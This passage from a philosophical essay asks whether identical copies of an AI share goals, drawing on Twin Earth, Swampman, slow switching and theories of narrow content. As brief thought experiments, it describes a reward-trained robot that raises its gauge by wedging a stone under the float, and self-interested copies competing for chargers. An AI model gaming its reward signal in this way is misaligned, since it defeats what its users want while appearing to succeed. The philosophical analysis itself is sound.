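Other philosophers consider how people use the machine. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat's bent metal strip, whose function is to measure temperature because somebody put it there to do that. If people used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function.

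Iwan Williams developed a similar idea for AI in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the 2026 ESPP conference. Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, including training. Williams prefers "deployment functions". A system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only taught it to predict text.

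On Williams's theory, the parts of a system get their functions from what they contribute to the whole, even if the engineers don't know what they contribute. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it formed tiny plates that resisted fracture. Williams holds that forming the plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans could not have conceived of such plates. Similarly, part of a neural network can have the function of carrying information about water though nobody designed it to, and if it fails to carry that information, it misrepresents. Theories based on training history also allow for such errors. Williams prefers his own mainly because researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to explain how it performs its present tasks, which may differ from the ones it was trained on.

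If deployment functions fix the object of a goal, the object depends on the machine's users. If a family kept the reward-trained robot to supply drinking water, the object of its goal would be something safe to drink, roughly as on the role reading. If a chemist bought the robot to collect H2O, the object would become H2O, even though the robot's weights had not changed. The language agent's goal would shift in the same way, and the typed instruction would be evidence of what its users want. It is unclear what the goal is about when designers and users want different things, or when the users have never considered whether XYZ would do. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme to which Williams belongs, lists the role of such intentions among its open questions.

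Williams's proposal concerns representations in general, and it seems less suitable for goals. Suppose the robot learned to raise the gauge, and in its new home it does so by wedging a stone under the float. Its users all want water, so if their purposes fixed its goal, the goal would be to supply water, and wedging the stone would be a malfunction. But the robot raises the gauge reliably and skilfully, and an engineer needs to know that to predict its next move. An AI's training and behaviour are better evidence of what it pursues than its deployment function, which describes what it ought to pursue from its users' point of view.

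### Alien contents

Most of these theories began as theories about people, and *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) discusses how to change them. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book kept externalism but removed details peculiar to human beings, such as the need for intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote one of the resulting principles, which says that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. Most writing about water comes from people's dealings with H2O, so the language agent's word "water" would refer to H2O. The principle is less decisive for the reward-trained robot, because either the liquid or the gauge could count as the main source of what it learned.

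Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model learned about the name, the principle implies that a bank's chatbot would refer to the boxer whenever it told another Muhammad his credit score. This probably shows only that the principle has to take account of context, as any theory of human names must. Their more serious objection is that most effects do not represent their causes, so a theory that drops intentions needs another way to explain why some do.

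In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever consider a more radical possibility. Suppose lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, court rulings and much else into an AI system. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which only needs a name. But if no combination of existing words could describe it, the system would have what Cappelen and Dever call alien content. Its metasemantics could be alien too, meaning that the facts that give its states their content would be unlike the facts that give people's states theirs. Fluent English would not rule this out, since a system might use English words to express contents of its own.

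Cappelen and Dever describe much of this as exploratory, and they argue only that alien contents are possible. They also doubt that familiar AI systems have anything like desires. But if some systems do have goals, the contents of those goals could be alien. Training might have left the robot with a goal that is satisfied by some tanks of H2O, some tanks of XYZ and a few empty tanks in a certain light, in a pattern no engineer can put into words. The kind, role and appearance readings would all only approximate that goal.

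Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with such a system. *Bridging* means finding a human content that resembles or overlaps with the alien one. An engineer could say that the robot wants water, more or less, and keep a list of the cases where the description fails. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content, for example by coining a word for the robot's category and learning to apply it from examples. People could also defer to the robot about what the word covers, as Putnam deferred to other people about elms. But someone who only defers could name the robot's goal without knowing whether achieving it would be harmless or disastrous.

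## Do identical copies of an AI in different environments have the same goals?

Putnam had to imagine a duplicate of Oscar, but engineers routinely duplicate AI systems. They can copy a trained network's weights and run them on thousands of machines. If an AI's goal depends partly on its history or surroundings, two internally identical copies could have different goals. Whether they do depends on how each copy got its weights and, for some goals, on where it now runs.

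### What is an internal duplicate of an AI?

We can usually define human duplicates as people who match in everything inside the skin. An AI system has no such obvious boundary. Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies of a neural network are still duplicates if one runs on a more powerful computer, and whether a database that the system regularly consults is part of it. They leave both questions open. They add that similar questions already arise for people because of the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a tool such as a notebook can be part of its owner's mind.

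A Twin Earth case requires copies that are internally identical, and copies with the same weights can still differ internally. A language agent can get its goal from a file that an engineer typed. If one copy's file contains "Keep the tank full of water" and another's contains "Sort the post", the copies have different goals because of an internal difference, not because of their environments. Most of the differences people encounter between copies are also internal. A bank's chatbot and a school's may have the same weights but different prompts (the text a model reads before it answers), and each soon has its own conversations to draw on.

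Hardware matters only if it changes the computation. A slower chip normally gives the same answers later, which doesn't matter for an essay but could matter a lot for a robot that has one second to close a valve. External tools are harder to classify. Suppose each copy looks up words in an online dictionary, and the dictionary on Twin Earth defines "water" as XYZ. If the dictionary is part of the AI, the copies are not duplicates. If it is outside the AI, it resembles the experts in Putnam's example who can tell elms from beeches. For a Twin Earth argument, it is safest to require the tools to match too, so that they can't explain any remaining difference in the copies' goals.

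Two AI systems are internal duplicates at a given moment if they have the same weights, the same program running them, the same prompt and memory, matching tools, and hardware that carries out the same computation. They may soon diverge because many language models generate text partly at random. Two duplicates can give different answers to the same question, and each copy's answer then becomes part of its memory.

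### A copy shipped to Twin Earth

Suppose engineers on Earth train a robot to collect H2O and start a copy of it on Twin Earth. Suppose also that the original's goal is about H2O, an assumption that is easier to defend if its training distinguished H2O from other liquids. What is the copy's goal about when it pumps its first tank of XYZ?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen White distinguished in 1982 between the context in which a thinker acquires a concept and the context in which a thought using it occurs. If Oscar were moved to Twin Earth, he would go on thinking about water, at least at first, and would probably mistake XYZ for it. Likewise, the shipped copy's goal is still about H2O, like the original's, so its tank of XYZ does not satisfy it.

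The copy seems to inherit the original's context of acquisition, even though it is a new machine that has never been near H2O. It has its weights because the original acquired them on Earth, and if the training had gone differently, the copy would be different too. A speaker can inherit a name in much the same way from people who met its bearer.

### Twin laboratories

Now suppose that a laboratory on Earth trains a robot with H2O, and its twin on Twin Earth separately trains another by the same procedure with XYZ. The sensors give the same readings and the random numbers used in training happen to match, so the two laboratories end up with bit-for-bit identical files.

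These robots acquired their goals in different places. If causal history fixes what a goal is about, one robot wants H2O and the other wants XYZ. White's distinction can be written as a function. Let *N* be the internal state that the robots share, *a* the context of acquisition and *o* the context of use. Then *N*(*a*) is itself a function, and *N*(*a*)(*o*) is the wide content. For a concept like water, *o* makes no difference to the result:

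| Robot | Acquired its goal on | Now runs on | Its goal is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's original | Earth | Earth | H2O |
| Copy of the original | Earth | Twin Earth | H2O |
| Twin laboratory's robot | Twin Earth | Twin Earth | XYZ |
| Copy of the twin's robot | Twin Earth | Earth | XYZ |

The second and third robots could stand side by side on Twin Earth, filling tanks from the same lake. They would be internal duplicates in the same surroundings, but only one would be achieving its goal.

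It matters that neither robot knows any chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an expert chemist whose beliefs explicitly concern H2O. His duplicate on Twin Earth has beliefs about H2O as well, and is simply wrong to think that it fills the lakes. Language models have read a great deal of chemistry. If two identical models both took their task to be filling the tank with H2O, they would probably have the same goal, wherever they were trained. (A planet where hydrogen was different too would start the argument again.)

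Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*, would drop the question of whether the robots share a concept. They build virtual agents in virtual worlds, where the programmer knows what everything is and can trace each link between an agent's internal states and the things around it. They think a researcher who can see all this no longer needs to talk about *the* concept of water. In their view, once we have said that H2O helped produce one robot's state and XYZ helped produce the other's, there is nothing more to ask. This describes the robots well, but it doesn't settle whether a tank of XYZ counts as success or failure, which is the main thing one wants to know about a goal.

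### Can a goal drift while the weights stay frozen?

The verdict on the shipped copy may change over time. In a thought experiment that Burge introduced in 1988 and Paul Boghossian took up in 1989, someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he never finds out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, externalists expect his word "water" to keep referring to H2O at first. After he has used the word around XYZ for long enough, and talked about the stuff with his new neighbours, it comes to refer to XYZ. Philosophers call this unnoticed change slow switching.

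Oscar's brain changes on Twin Earth because he forms new memories there. Many AI systems, however, have frozen weights, which do not change after training. Suppose the shipped robot also has no lasting memory. After three years of pumping XYZ, it is internally the same as on the day it arrived. Could its goal have changed from H2O to XYZ?

Externalism allows the content of the robot's goals to change without any internal change. The robot on its first day and the same robot three years later are internal duplicates, and externalists already accept that duplicates can differ in content. Whether the content has changed depends on whether the relevant things outside the robot have changed.

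The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes the philosopher Jane Heal's test for when a switch has happened. On Putnam's theory, certain samples set the standard for what else counts as "water", and Heal argues that speakers can use samples this way only because they remember and can recognise them. A switch has happened once remembered samples from the new environment set the standard. A robot that remembers nothing can't meet this condition, so on Heal's test its goal stays about H2O however long it works on Twin Earth. A language agent that keeps a log might meet it, because its log could fill up with entries such as "good water in the north lake" and the north lake could become its standard. But the agent's memory would then have changed, so this would not be a case of goal drift in an unchanged system.

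If the purposes of a machine's users determine its goal, as Williams's theory of deployment functions would suggest, the goal can change even if nothing inside the machine does. For example, the goal could change as soon as the robot passed to owners who had only ever known XYZ.

Even when a switch does happen, the result is unclear. The new concept may replace the old one or exist alongside it, or "water" may come to cover both liquids. Heal points out that in the first few days Oscar would explain what he meant by mentioning both the liquid in the glass in front of him and the ice he skated on last winter, which are different substances. Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting Oscar by his present environment unless there is a reason not to, for example that he has only just arrived or is recalling a particular event on Earth. An agent that had worked on Twin Earth for years could still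 be right to fetch H2O if someone asked for "the water we tested before the move".

The agent can't detect a switch by examining its own goal, even if it reports that goal accurately. Burge argued that some judgements about one's own thoughts are self-verifying, since to judge "I am thinking that water is wet" is already to think that water is wet. If the agent reports, "My goal is to keep the tank full of water", its report may likewise be true both before and after a switch, because the meaning of "water" in the report changes along with the content of the goal.

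Boghossian used slow switching to argue that Oscar never knew what he was thinking. If Oscar forgets nothing, he should still know later whatever he knew before the move. But once XYZ has replaced H2O in his thoughts, he can no longer think about H2O, and so doesn't know that he once did. Since he has forgotten nothing, he can't have known it at the time either. One externalist reply is that memory can preserve an old concept after a person has acquired a new one. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent's log, which may hold the original instruction word for word even though the agent may now read "water" there as XYZ. An engineer who wanted to know what the instruction was about would do better to look up where the agent came from.

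### Weights that arose by chance

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the robot's weights exactly. Even for a small network of a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, the chance is one in 2^16,000,000, so nobody needs to plan for this. But the case is a clean test of whether the robot's goals depend on its history.

It is a machine version of Swampman. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his replica, Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, or mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson doubts that Swampman has any thoughts at all.

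On this view, the robot with random weights has no goal when someone first switches it on. Davidson does not think that artificial things are unable to think. He writes in a footnote that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a suitable causal history, and the same could be true of the robot. (If its weights are frozen and it has no memory, it is hard to see what time would do for it.)

Fodor took the opposite view. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes his argument that Swampman means water by "water" because water *would* cause him to use the word in the situations closest to his actual one. What caused him to use it in the past is irrelevant. On this theory, the robot with random weights would have a goal about water from the start. But the theory has an awkward consequence for copies. If Davidson's Twin Earth counterpart were instantly moved to Earth, he would at once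 mean water by "water". By the same reasoning, the copy shipped to Twin Earth would want XYZ on arrival, and could never mistake XYZ for what it wanted.

*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* argues for a compromise based on the difference between having no history and having a history that contains nothing. A record of past use normally outweighs how the speaker is disposed to use a word now, so the travelling twin is mistaken about the local liquid. Swampman has no such record, so an interpreter can go by how he will probably use the word. We can then say both that the shipped copy wants H2O and that a randomly produced robot on Earth has a goal from its first day. The drawback is that the robot's current goal depends on what it is likely to encounter later. If a lorry is waiting to take the robot to a spaceport, it is unclear on this theory which liquid the robot wants.

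The same paper describes a second Swampman, who appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. He could not think about the city of Berkeley, but perhaps he could think about houses and toasters, since a toaster is defined mostly by what it does. A visitor to a planet where everything had a different chemical make-up would be wrong to call the local yellow metal "gold", but could correctly call a machine that toasted bread a toaster. Goals are therefore much more likely to stay the same across environments on the role reading than on the kind reading. A robot that wants something drinkable in its tank has the same goal on either planet, whether its weights were made in a laboratory or arose by chance.

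### Simulated water

Oved and colleagues note that engineers often build a virtual robot in a virtual world first because this makes a physical robot cheaper to design. The same weights may therefore run in both a simulation and a real machine. If the simulation is good enough, both copies receive the same inputs, and each calculates that its tank is full. The question is whether they want the same stuff.

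Putnam's argument about brains in a vat suggests that identical copies of an AI in different environments might have different goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes brains that have always been in a vat, in a situation that arose at random. Putnam argued that such a brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees, because nothing connects its use of the word with any tree. Similarly, if a Martian on a treeless Mars saw a blob of paint and formed a mental image exactly like a human's image of a tree, the Martian would not be thinking of a tree. Putnam thought that the brain's word might instead refer to something in the vat's electronics, such as the part of the program that produces its experiences of trees.

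Chalmers draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* argues that a brain that has always been in a vat has largely correct beliefs about its world. Chalmers later defended the view that if we are living in a lifelong simulation, the objects around us are real and consist of bits at a level below quarks. Quotations collected by Gaultier (2023) show that Chalmers accepts that some of our beliefs would then be false, such as the belief that flowers are not digital. But he regards these as mostly scientific or philosophical beliefs, and thinks our everyday beliefs would still be true.

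If Chalmers is right, a robot that has always lived in a simulation can have a goal about simulated water and can really achieve it. An engineer who says that nothing in the computer is wet is also right, because the engineer is talking about ordinary water. Simulated water plays roughly the same role for this robot as XYZ does for the robot in the twin laboratory. So two AIs with identical weights, one trained in such a simulation and the other outside it, would have different goals.

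As before, the goal depends on where the AI acquired it. If engineers train a robot on real tanks and then run a copy in a simulation, the copy still wants H2O, which a simulated tank can't provide. The reverse order is more troubling because it is the usual one in robotics. A robot that learned in a simulation and now works in a kitchen would seem to have a goal about simulated water, so it would be making a mistake whenever it filled a tank with H2O.

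That conclusion is hard to believe, and Putnam's argument doesn't entail it. He stipulated that the brains' situation arose at random, with no scientist behind it, so that nothing could connect their words to trees. A robotics simulation, by contrast, has programmers who modelled its liquid on real water. A child who learns the word "elephant" from picture books can want to see a real elephant, not another picture. Similarly, a language agent trained in a simulation could have a goal about real water, since its word "water" comes from people who use it for real water. The case is weaker for a robot that learned from reward alone. Its reward depended on numbers in the program, and although H2O influenced the programmers' choice of those numbers, the robot had no way to care about that influence.

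### "Keep my battery charged"

The last kind of goal can differ between identical copies even on the same planet. If two identical robots in one room are each given the goal "keep my battery charged", each will look after its own battery. If there is only one charger, they will compete for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about belief. Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is wrong, because he is in room 251. If the two thoughts have the same content, that content must be true or false relative to a thinker and a time, not just a world.

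The philosophers David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm developed this idea into a general theory. According to Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (2009), they held that what a person believes or wants is a property rather than a proposition. To want to be warm is to want to have the property of being warm. To show the kind of thought the theory handles well, Turner describes a man who sees someone with a stained collar and does not realise that he is looking in a mirror. A robot could make the same mistake. It might see a robot with a low battery in a mirror and set off to help it instead of plugging itself in.

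On the property theory, the two robots want the same thing, namely to have a charged battery. On the more traditional theory, robot A wants A's battery to be charged and robot B wants B's to be. Cappelen and Dever think that a traditional theorist cannot strictly translate what a property theorist says, because the two recognise different sorts of content. But they describe a natural way to match the contents up: if an agent A ascribes a property to itself, the corresponding proposition is that A has that property. A utility function can show what each description of the robots captures. Let *u*(*w*, *x*) be the charge in *x*'s battery in world *w*. Both robots have the same *u*. But suppose that in *w*₁ robot A is at 100 per cent and B at 10, and in *w*₂ it is the other way round. Then

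*u*(*w*₁, A) = 100 > *u*(*w*₂, A) = 10, while *u*(*w*₁, B) = 10 < *u*(*w*₂, B) = 100.

The robots share a rule and rank the two outcomes in opposite ways.

Here the goal's object depends on the context of use, not the context of acquisition. If engineers train a network in robot A to look after its own battery and then copy it to robot B, the copy will look after B's battery. If the network had instead learned to look after "the battery of unit 17", a copy in unit 18 would cross the room to charge unit 17 and might let itself run flat. The two goals lead to the same behaviour while there is only one robot, but an engineer could tell them apart by moving the network to another body.

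People generally act on first-person thoughts. *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan, 2019) describes Mary, who flaps her arms because she thinks "Sam will laugh if I flap my arms like this". Philosophers dispute whether such thoughts have a special connection to action. For software, it is often unclear what "me" would refer to. A language agent told to protect itself might take "itself" to mean its current conversation, the computer it runs on, or its weights. If it takes "itself" to mean its weights, all its copies have the same thing to protect and no reason to compete.

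### What a test on one copy can establish

Suppose a laboratory tests one robot thoroughly and then sends out a thousand exact copies. What the testers learned about the first robot's dispositions holds for all of them. Given the same inputs, each will make the same movements, or the same movements with the same probabilities if its program involves chance.

The same movements may have different results in different environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an astronaut on the Moon, who can easily lift a hundred kilograms, with someone on Earth who can't. The astronaut is not necessarily stronger, and to find out one would have to test both people in the same place. Duplicates have the same powers in this sense, but they use them in different places. Identical robots might work at identical control panels in two factories, with the third valve connected to a water main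 in one and to a tank of solvent in the other. Tests at the first factory can show that the robot opens the valve whenever the gauge is low, but not that this is safe at the second.

The tests also don't settle what another copy's goal is about. If the testers establish that the first robot's goal is about H2O, they can conclude the same about copies made from it, at least when they are new, but not about a twin laboratory's robot, even though every test would give the same result. To tell these machines apart, someone has to check where each file came from. Davidson similarly argued that a person could learn whether his own beliefs were about water or its twin by finding out how the liquids differ and which of them he has dealt with.

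When an AI's goals refer to itself, testing a single copy can also miss problems that arise when there are many. A robot that wants its own battery charged may behave perfectly alone in a laboratory with one charger, but a hundred copies in a warehouse with ten chargers may compete for them. Engineers would not find this problem by testing the same robot alone a hundred times.

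## Is there a goal content that all identical copies share?

The robots from the Earth laboratory and the twin laboratory have identical weights, yet the first seems to want H2O and the second XYZ. Moderate internalists accept this difference but think the two robots also share a narrow content. If they are right, an engineer could state part of what a machine is pursuing without finding out where its weights came from. Philosophers have offered several arguments that narrow content exists and at least five theories of what it is. One way to test the theories is to apply each to the same goal, "keep the tank full of water".

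### Arguments for a shared content

Fodor's causal argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that an agent's causal powers are internal, so the content that explains its behaviour must be internal too. If both robots stand beside the same lake, both lower their hoses. The same explanation should cover both movements, so there is no need to explain one by a desire for H2O and the other by a desire for XYZ.

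Burge replies that people usually judge causal powers relative to a normal environment, as in his example of the heart. In their normal environments, one robot supplies its owners with H2O and the other supplies XYZ. Explaining why a boiler on Earth has not corroded may require mentioning H2O, but explaining why the hose went down does not.

In 1991 Fodor defended a more careful version. He accepted that some relations to the outside world, such as being a planet, affect what a thing can do, but others, such as belonging to a universe in which a certain coin landed heads, do not. His rule was roughly that a relation is causally irrelevant to any outcome that is logically connected to it. For example, the Earth robot's pumping counts as an attempt to get H2O because the robot's goal is about H2O, but this follows from how we describe attempts and goals, so it identifies no cause. The Internet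 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the externalist reply that relations to distant objects can still affect behaviour indirectly, as when H2O in the training tanks helped shape the Earth robot's weights. But XYZ shaped the other robot's weights in the same way, so this influence does not explain any difference in what the robots do. By 1995 Fodor no longer thought that narrow content was important for psychology.

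The argument makes it likely that something internal explains the robots' common behaviour, but it is less clear that this is a content. An engineer can explain every movement of the hose by listing the weights, the program and the inputs, without mentioning what any of them is about. A defender of narrow content has to show that this explanation leaves something out. One candidate is that the robot would have fetched a bucket if the hose had split, since a goal explains why two such different movements would have served equally well.

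The claim that duplicates act alike also faces a difficulty. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's case of two species. One species has brains that work only because cosmic rays strike them every hundredth of a second, and the other has brains that work only without such rays. For a moment, members of the two species could have physically identical brains while one drove down a road and the other played the saxophone. Chalmers responds by requiring duplicates to share "local dispositions", meaning tendencies to pass from one internal state to another. Duplicate AI systems meet this requirement if they run the same program on the same weights.

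Another argument for narrow content concerns rationality. Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English by living there, and comes to believe what he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, but he hasn't reasoned badly. A natural response is that the two beliefs differ in narrow content, and that we should judge his rationality by that content.

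A language agent could get into the same position. Suppose its manual has an instruction to keep Tank 4 full, and a foreman tells it to drain the old tank by the gate. The agent doesn't know that these are the same tank, so it pumps water in through one pipe and out through another. An engineer who described its goals only by their wide content would call them contradictory and might mistake the missing information for a fault in the agent's logic.

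Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre takes it to be, and that "London is pretty" is too crude a description. But he denies that a better description has to be narrow. How the world is according to Pierre may depend on his surroundings and community just as much as the words other people use to report his beliefs do. The tank example supports Stalnaker. "The tank that the manual calls Tank 4" and "the tank that the foreman pointed out" distinguish the agent's goals well enough, and both phrases mention things outside the agent. The rationality argument therefore shows that a goal's content can include more than the object it is about, but not that all duplicates share this additional content.

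Some philosophers argue from conscious experience instead. They hold that what an experience is like determines some of what it is about. They also hold that an exact copy of a human brain, kept in a vat and fed the right signals, would have the same experiences as the original. This argument applies to an AI system only if the system is conscious, and even then it might apply only to perception. Extending it to goals also requires accepting that wanting something has a distinctive feel that determines what one wants.

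### A description, or a role in the computation

The most obvious theory is that the narrow content of "water" is a description that suits both twins. The shared goal might then be to keep the tank full of *the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here*. H2O fits this description on Earth and XYZ fits it on Twin Earth. ("Here" has to mean the place where the robot acquired its goal. Otherwise a robot shipped to Twin Earth would want XYZ on arrival.)

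Other words in the description may have wide content too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a twin in whose surroundings "liquid" refers to very finely granulated solids. A robot that had only pumped such a powder could be in the same internal state as one that had pumped water, if its sensors could not distinguish the two. Replacing "liquid" with a further description may introduce other words that need replacing in turn.

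If an engineer keeps replacing words, the description will eventually mention only the robot's own signals. "Full" might become a gauge reading above 0.95, and "clear liquid" a certain pattern in the camera image. Every duplicate would share this content, but it is only the appearance reading of the goal, and a screen in front of the camera and a stone under the float would satisfy it. The engineer could add "whatever normally causes these signals". Chalmers thinks that Putnam's cases do not extend to the core use of "cause", so this phrase might mean the same thing for every duplicate. But the signals have several causes, which was also a problem for the theory of causal history, and the description would still have to specify which one the robot is pursuing.

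An engineer may not need a goal content that every possible duplicate shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, narrowness can be a matter of degree, depending on how remote a possibility one has to consider before a duplicate's content differs. If a company trains and uses its robots only where the lakes hold H2O, the goal "keep the tank full of water" is narrow enough for its purposes.

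Ned Block proposed a different theory in 1986, that a state's narrow content is its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in reasoning and decisions between the senses and behaviour. The theory works best for logical words. Suppose an agent has an internal symbol \*. If believing both P and Q tends to make the agent believe P\*Q, and believing P\*Q tends to make it believe both P and Q, then the symbol seems to mean "and". Similarly, the robot might have an internal state that arises when its camera shows a lake, makes it lower the hose if the tank is low, and makes it switch on a heater if the temperature falls below zero. Duplicates with the same dispositions share these conceptual roles.

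But conceptual roles change too easily. If one robot learns that water conducts electricity, it will keep the hose away from sockets, and its water state will have a new role. If every such connection is part of the content, the robot now has a different goal from an otherwise identical robot that hasn't learned this. We would normally say that both robots still want a full tank and that one knows more about filling it safely. To say that, the theory's defenders must separate the connections that fix the goal from those that only reflect the robot's beliefs, which is hard to do.

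A conceptual role also lacks satisfaction conditions. An engineer who knew all the state's causes and effects could predict when the pump will start and stop, but could not tell from them whether a tank of XYZ would satisfy the goal. Block himself asked "is narrow content really content?" and left open whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine it.

### A function from environments to goals

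White and Fodor identify narrow content with a function that takes an environment and returns a wide content. Fodor's simpler version puts White's contexts of acquisition and use into a single context. For the robots' goal, the function *N* gives:

*N*(learned from H2O) = the tank is full of H2O

*N*(learned from XYZ) = the tank is full of XYZ

This describes what the robots have in common, but it is hard to put the shared goal into words, since an English sentence expressing it would have wide content. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested a bracket notation, in which a robot has the goal *[keep the tank full of water]* if it, or some duplicate of it, has the wide goal of keeping the tank full of water. But very different machines can have the same wide goal. A language agent that has read chemistry textbooks and a robot that learned from carefully tested tanks of H2O might both want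 H2O. Under this notation they would have the same narrow goal, although only the language agent would change its behaviour on reading that a lake contained XYZ.

A more serious problem is that *N* alone doesn't set a condition that a tank can meet. We can't say whether a tank of XYZ satisfies *N* until we know where the robot learned its goal. There are also too many functions to choose from. One returns H2O for Earth, XYZ for Twin Earth and lamp oil for Mars, and observations of robots on the first two planets would never rule it out. A useful theory would have to identify the procedure that gives the robot's internal state its object in each environment.

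### The diagonal proposition

Stalnaker introduced the diagonal proposition for another purpose, but it offers a way to turn *N* into a condition that a tank can meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Oscar's belief that a beaker contains water, and the same method works for the robot's goal. Suppose the robot is in the same internal state in three environments, but the liquid it learned its goal from and the contents of its tank may vary.

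| The robot's environment | If the tank held XYZ | If the tank held H2O | If the tank held sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned from XYZ; tank holds XYZ | **satisfied** | not satisfied | not satisfied |
| 2. Learned from H2O; tank holds H2O | not satisfied | **satisfied** | not satisfied |
| 3. Learned from H2O; tank holds sulphuric acid | not satisfied | satisfied | **not satisfied** |

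Each row shows the wide goal that the robot has in that environment. The second and third rows match because the robot learned from H2O in both. The entries in bold, from top left to bottom right, show whether the robot's goal is satisfied by what its tank actually holds in each environment. If *w*(*c*) is what the tank holds in environment *c*, the diagonal is

*D*(*c*) = *N*(*c*)(*w*(*c*)).

In words, the diagonal goal is to have the tank full of *the stuff that this goal came from*. A robot that knows no chemistry can have this goal, because it doesn't need to know which row of the table describes it. The diagonal differs from both the appearance reading and the role reading of "water". The acid might look like water to the camera, so it could satisfy the appearance reading, but it doesn't satisfy the diagonal. If we add a fourth environment, in which the robot learned from H2O and its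 tank holds XYZ, the XYZ satisfies the role reading but not the diagonal, because the robot didn't learn from it. The diagonal is therefore closest to the kind reading, except that the environment determines which kind counts.

To draw up such a table, we have to decide what "the same internal state" means, and Block and Stalnaker argue that every obvious choice gives the wrong result. Suppose we hold fixed only the numbers in the robot's computer. Someone could have connected an identical computer to a greenhouse, with a thermometer in place of the gauge and a heater in place of the pump. Its goal would presumably be to keep the greenhouse warm. The diagonal of "keep the tank full of water" would then include environments with a warm greenhouse and no tank. If we hold fixed the wide goal of having H2O, we leave out the twin laboratory's robot, which the theory was meant to include. If we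 hold fixed the narrow content, we have to know already what that content is.

The greenhouse raises a problem for the other theories too. If "internal" covers only the computer, the greenhouse controller is a duplicate, and any content that all duplicates share can't be about water or even tanks. An engineer could exclude the greenhouse by counting the camera, gauge and pump as parts of the machine, or by considering only environments in which they are connected as the wiring diagram shows. But the resulting content is narrow only relative to that choice.

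Chalmers raises two further objections. The diagonal is built from wide contents, so working it out requires already knowing what the robot's goal would be about in each environment. It is also defined only for environments that contain the mental state. His example is the thought *someone is thinking*, which should be false in a world without thinkers, but the diagonal gives it no truth value there. This matters less for a goal that guides action, because an agent has to exist to choose. But the diagonal still couldn't be used to rank a world where the tank stayed full and nobody had ever built the robot.

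Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, reaches a similar pattern without starting from wide content. He considers *scenarios*, which are complete ways the world might be for all a thinker can tell by reasoning alone, including who and when the thinker is. A thought's narrow content is the set of scenarios it endorses. If Oscar accepted that the liquid in his lakes had always been XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ, so his thought "the tank is full of water" endorses a scenario in which his lakes and the tank hold XYZ. It also endorses one in which they hold H2O. Lewis defended a related view. Descriptions of scenarios must avoid words like "water" that are open to Twin Earth cases, and critics doubt that the remaining vocabulary is rich enough. In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers applies the account to states such as beliefs, which aim to fit the world. A goal instead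 aims to make the world fit it, so the account needs an extension to cover goals. The natural one is to let a goal endorse the same scenarios as the thought that the agent has achieved it. This could work for a language agent, which can reason about scenarios, but is hard to apply to a reward-trained robot, which can't.

### Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's critique

The philosophers Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued in their book *Narrow Content* (2018) that narrow content is unlikely to play any useful theoretical role. *Précis of narrow content* (Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne 2020) summarises the definition they start from. A content assignment is any rule that gives every possible thought a content. It is narrow if it always gives the same content to two thoughts with the same *qualitative agential profile*, meaning that the thoughts are alike in themselves and have matching places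 in their thinkers' inner lives. "Qualitative" excludes facts about which particular thing is involved, so being square is a qualitative property, but being this particular square is not.

By this definition, narrow assignments exist. One of them gives every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4, which is useless. The interesting question is whether a narrow assignment can also do something that content is supposed to do. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne focus on truth. A thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, should determine whether the thought is true. Likewise, a goal's content should determine whether the agent has achieved the goal.

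Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne ask which circumstances we have to specify to tell whether a thought is true. The possible world is not enough, since Varnsen and his duplicate live in the same world but only one of them is right to think "I am in room 250". So we also have to specify the agent. They then describe Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats endlessly while her surroundings change, so that the same thought is true at one time and false at another. We therefore have to specify the time as well. A robot that someone resets every night comes close to Loop Lady's situation, although its days are not quite alike if one of them was the first.

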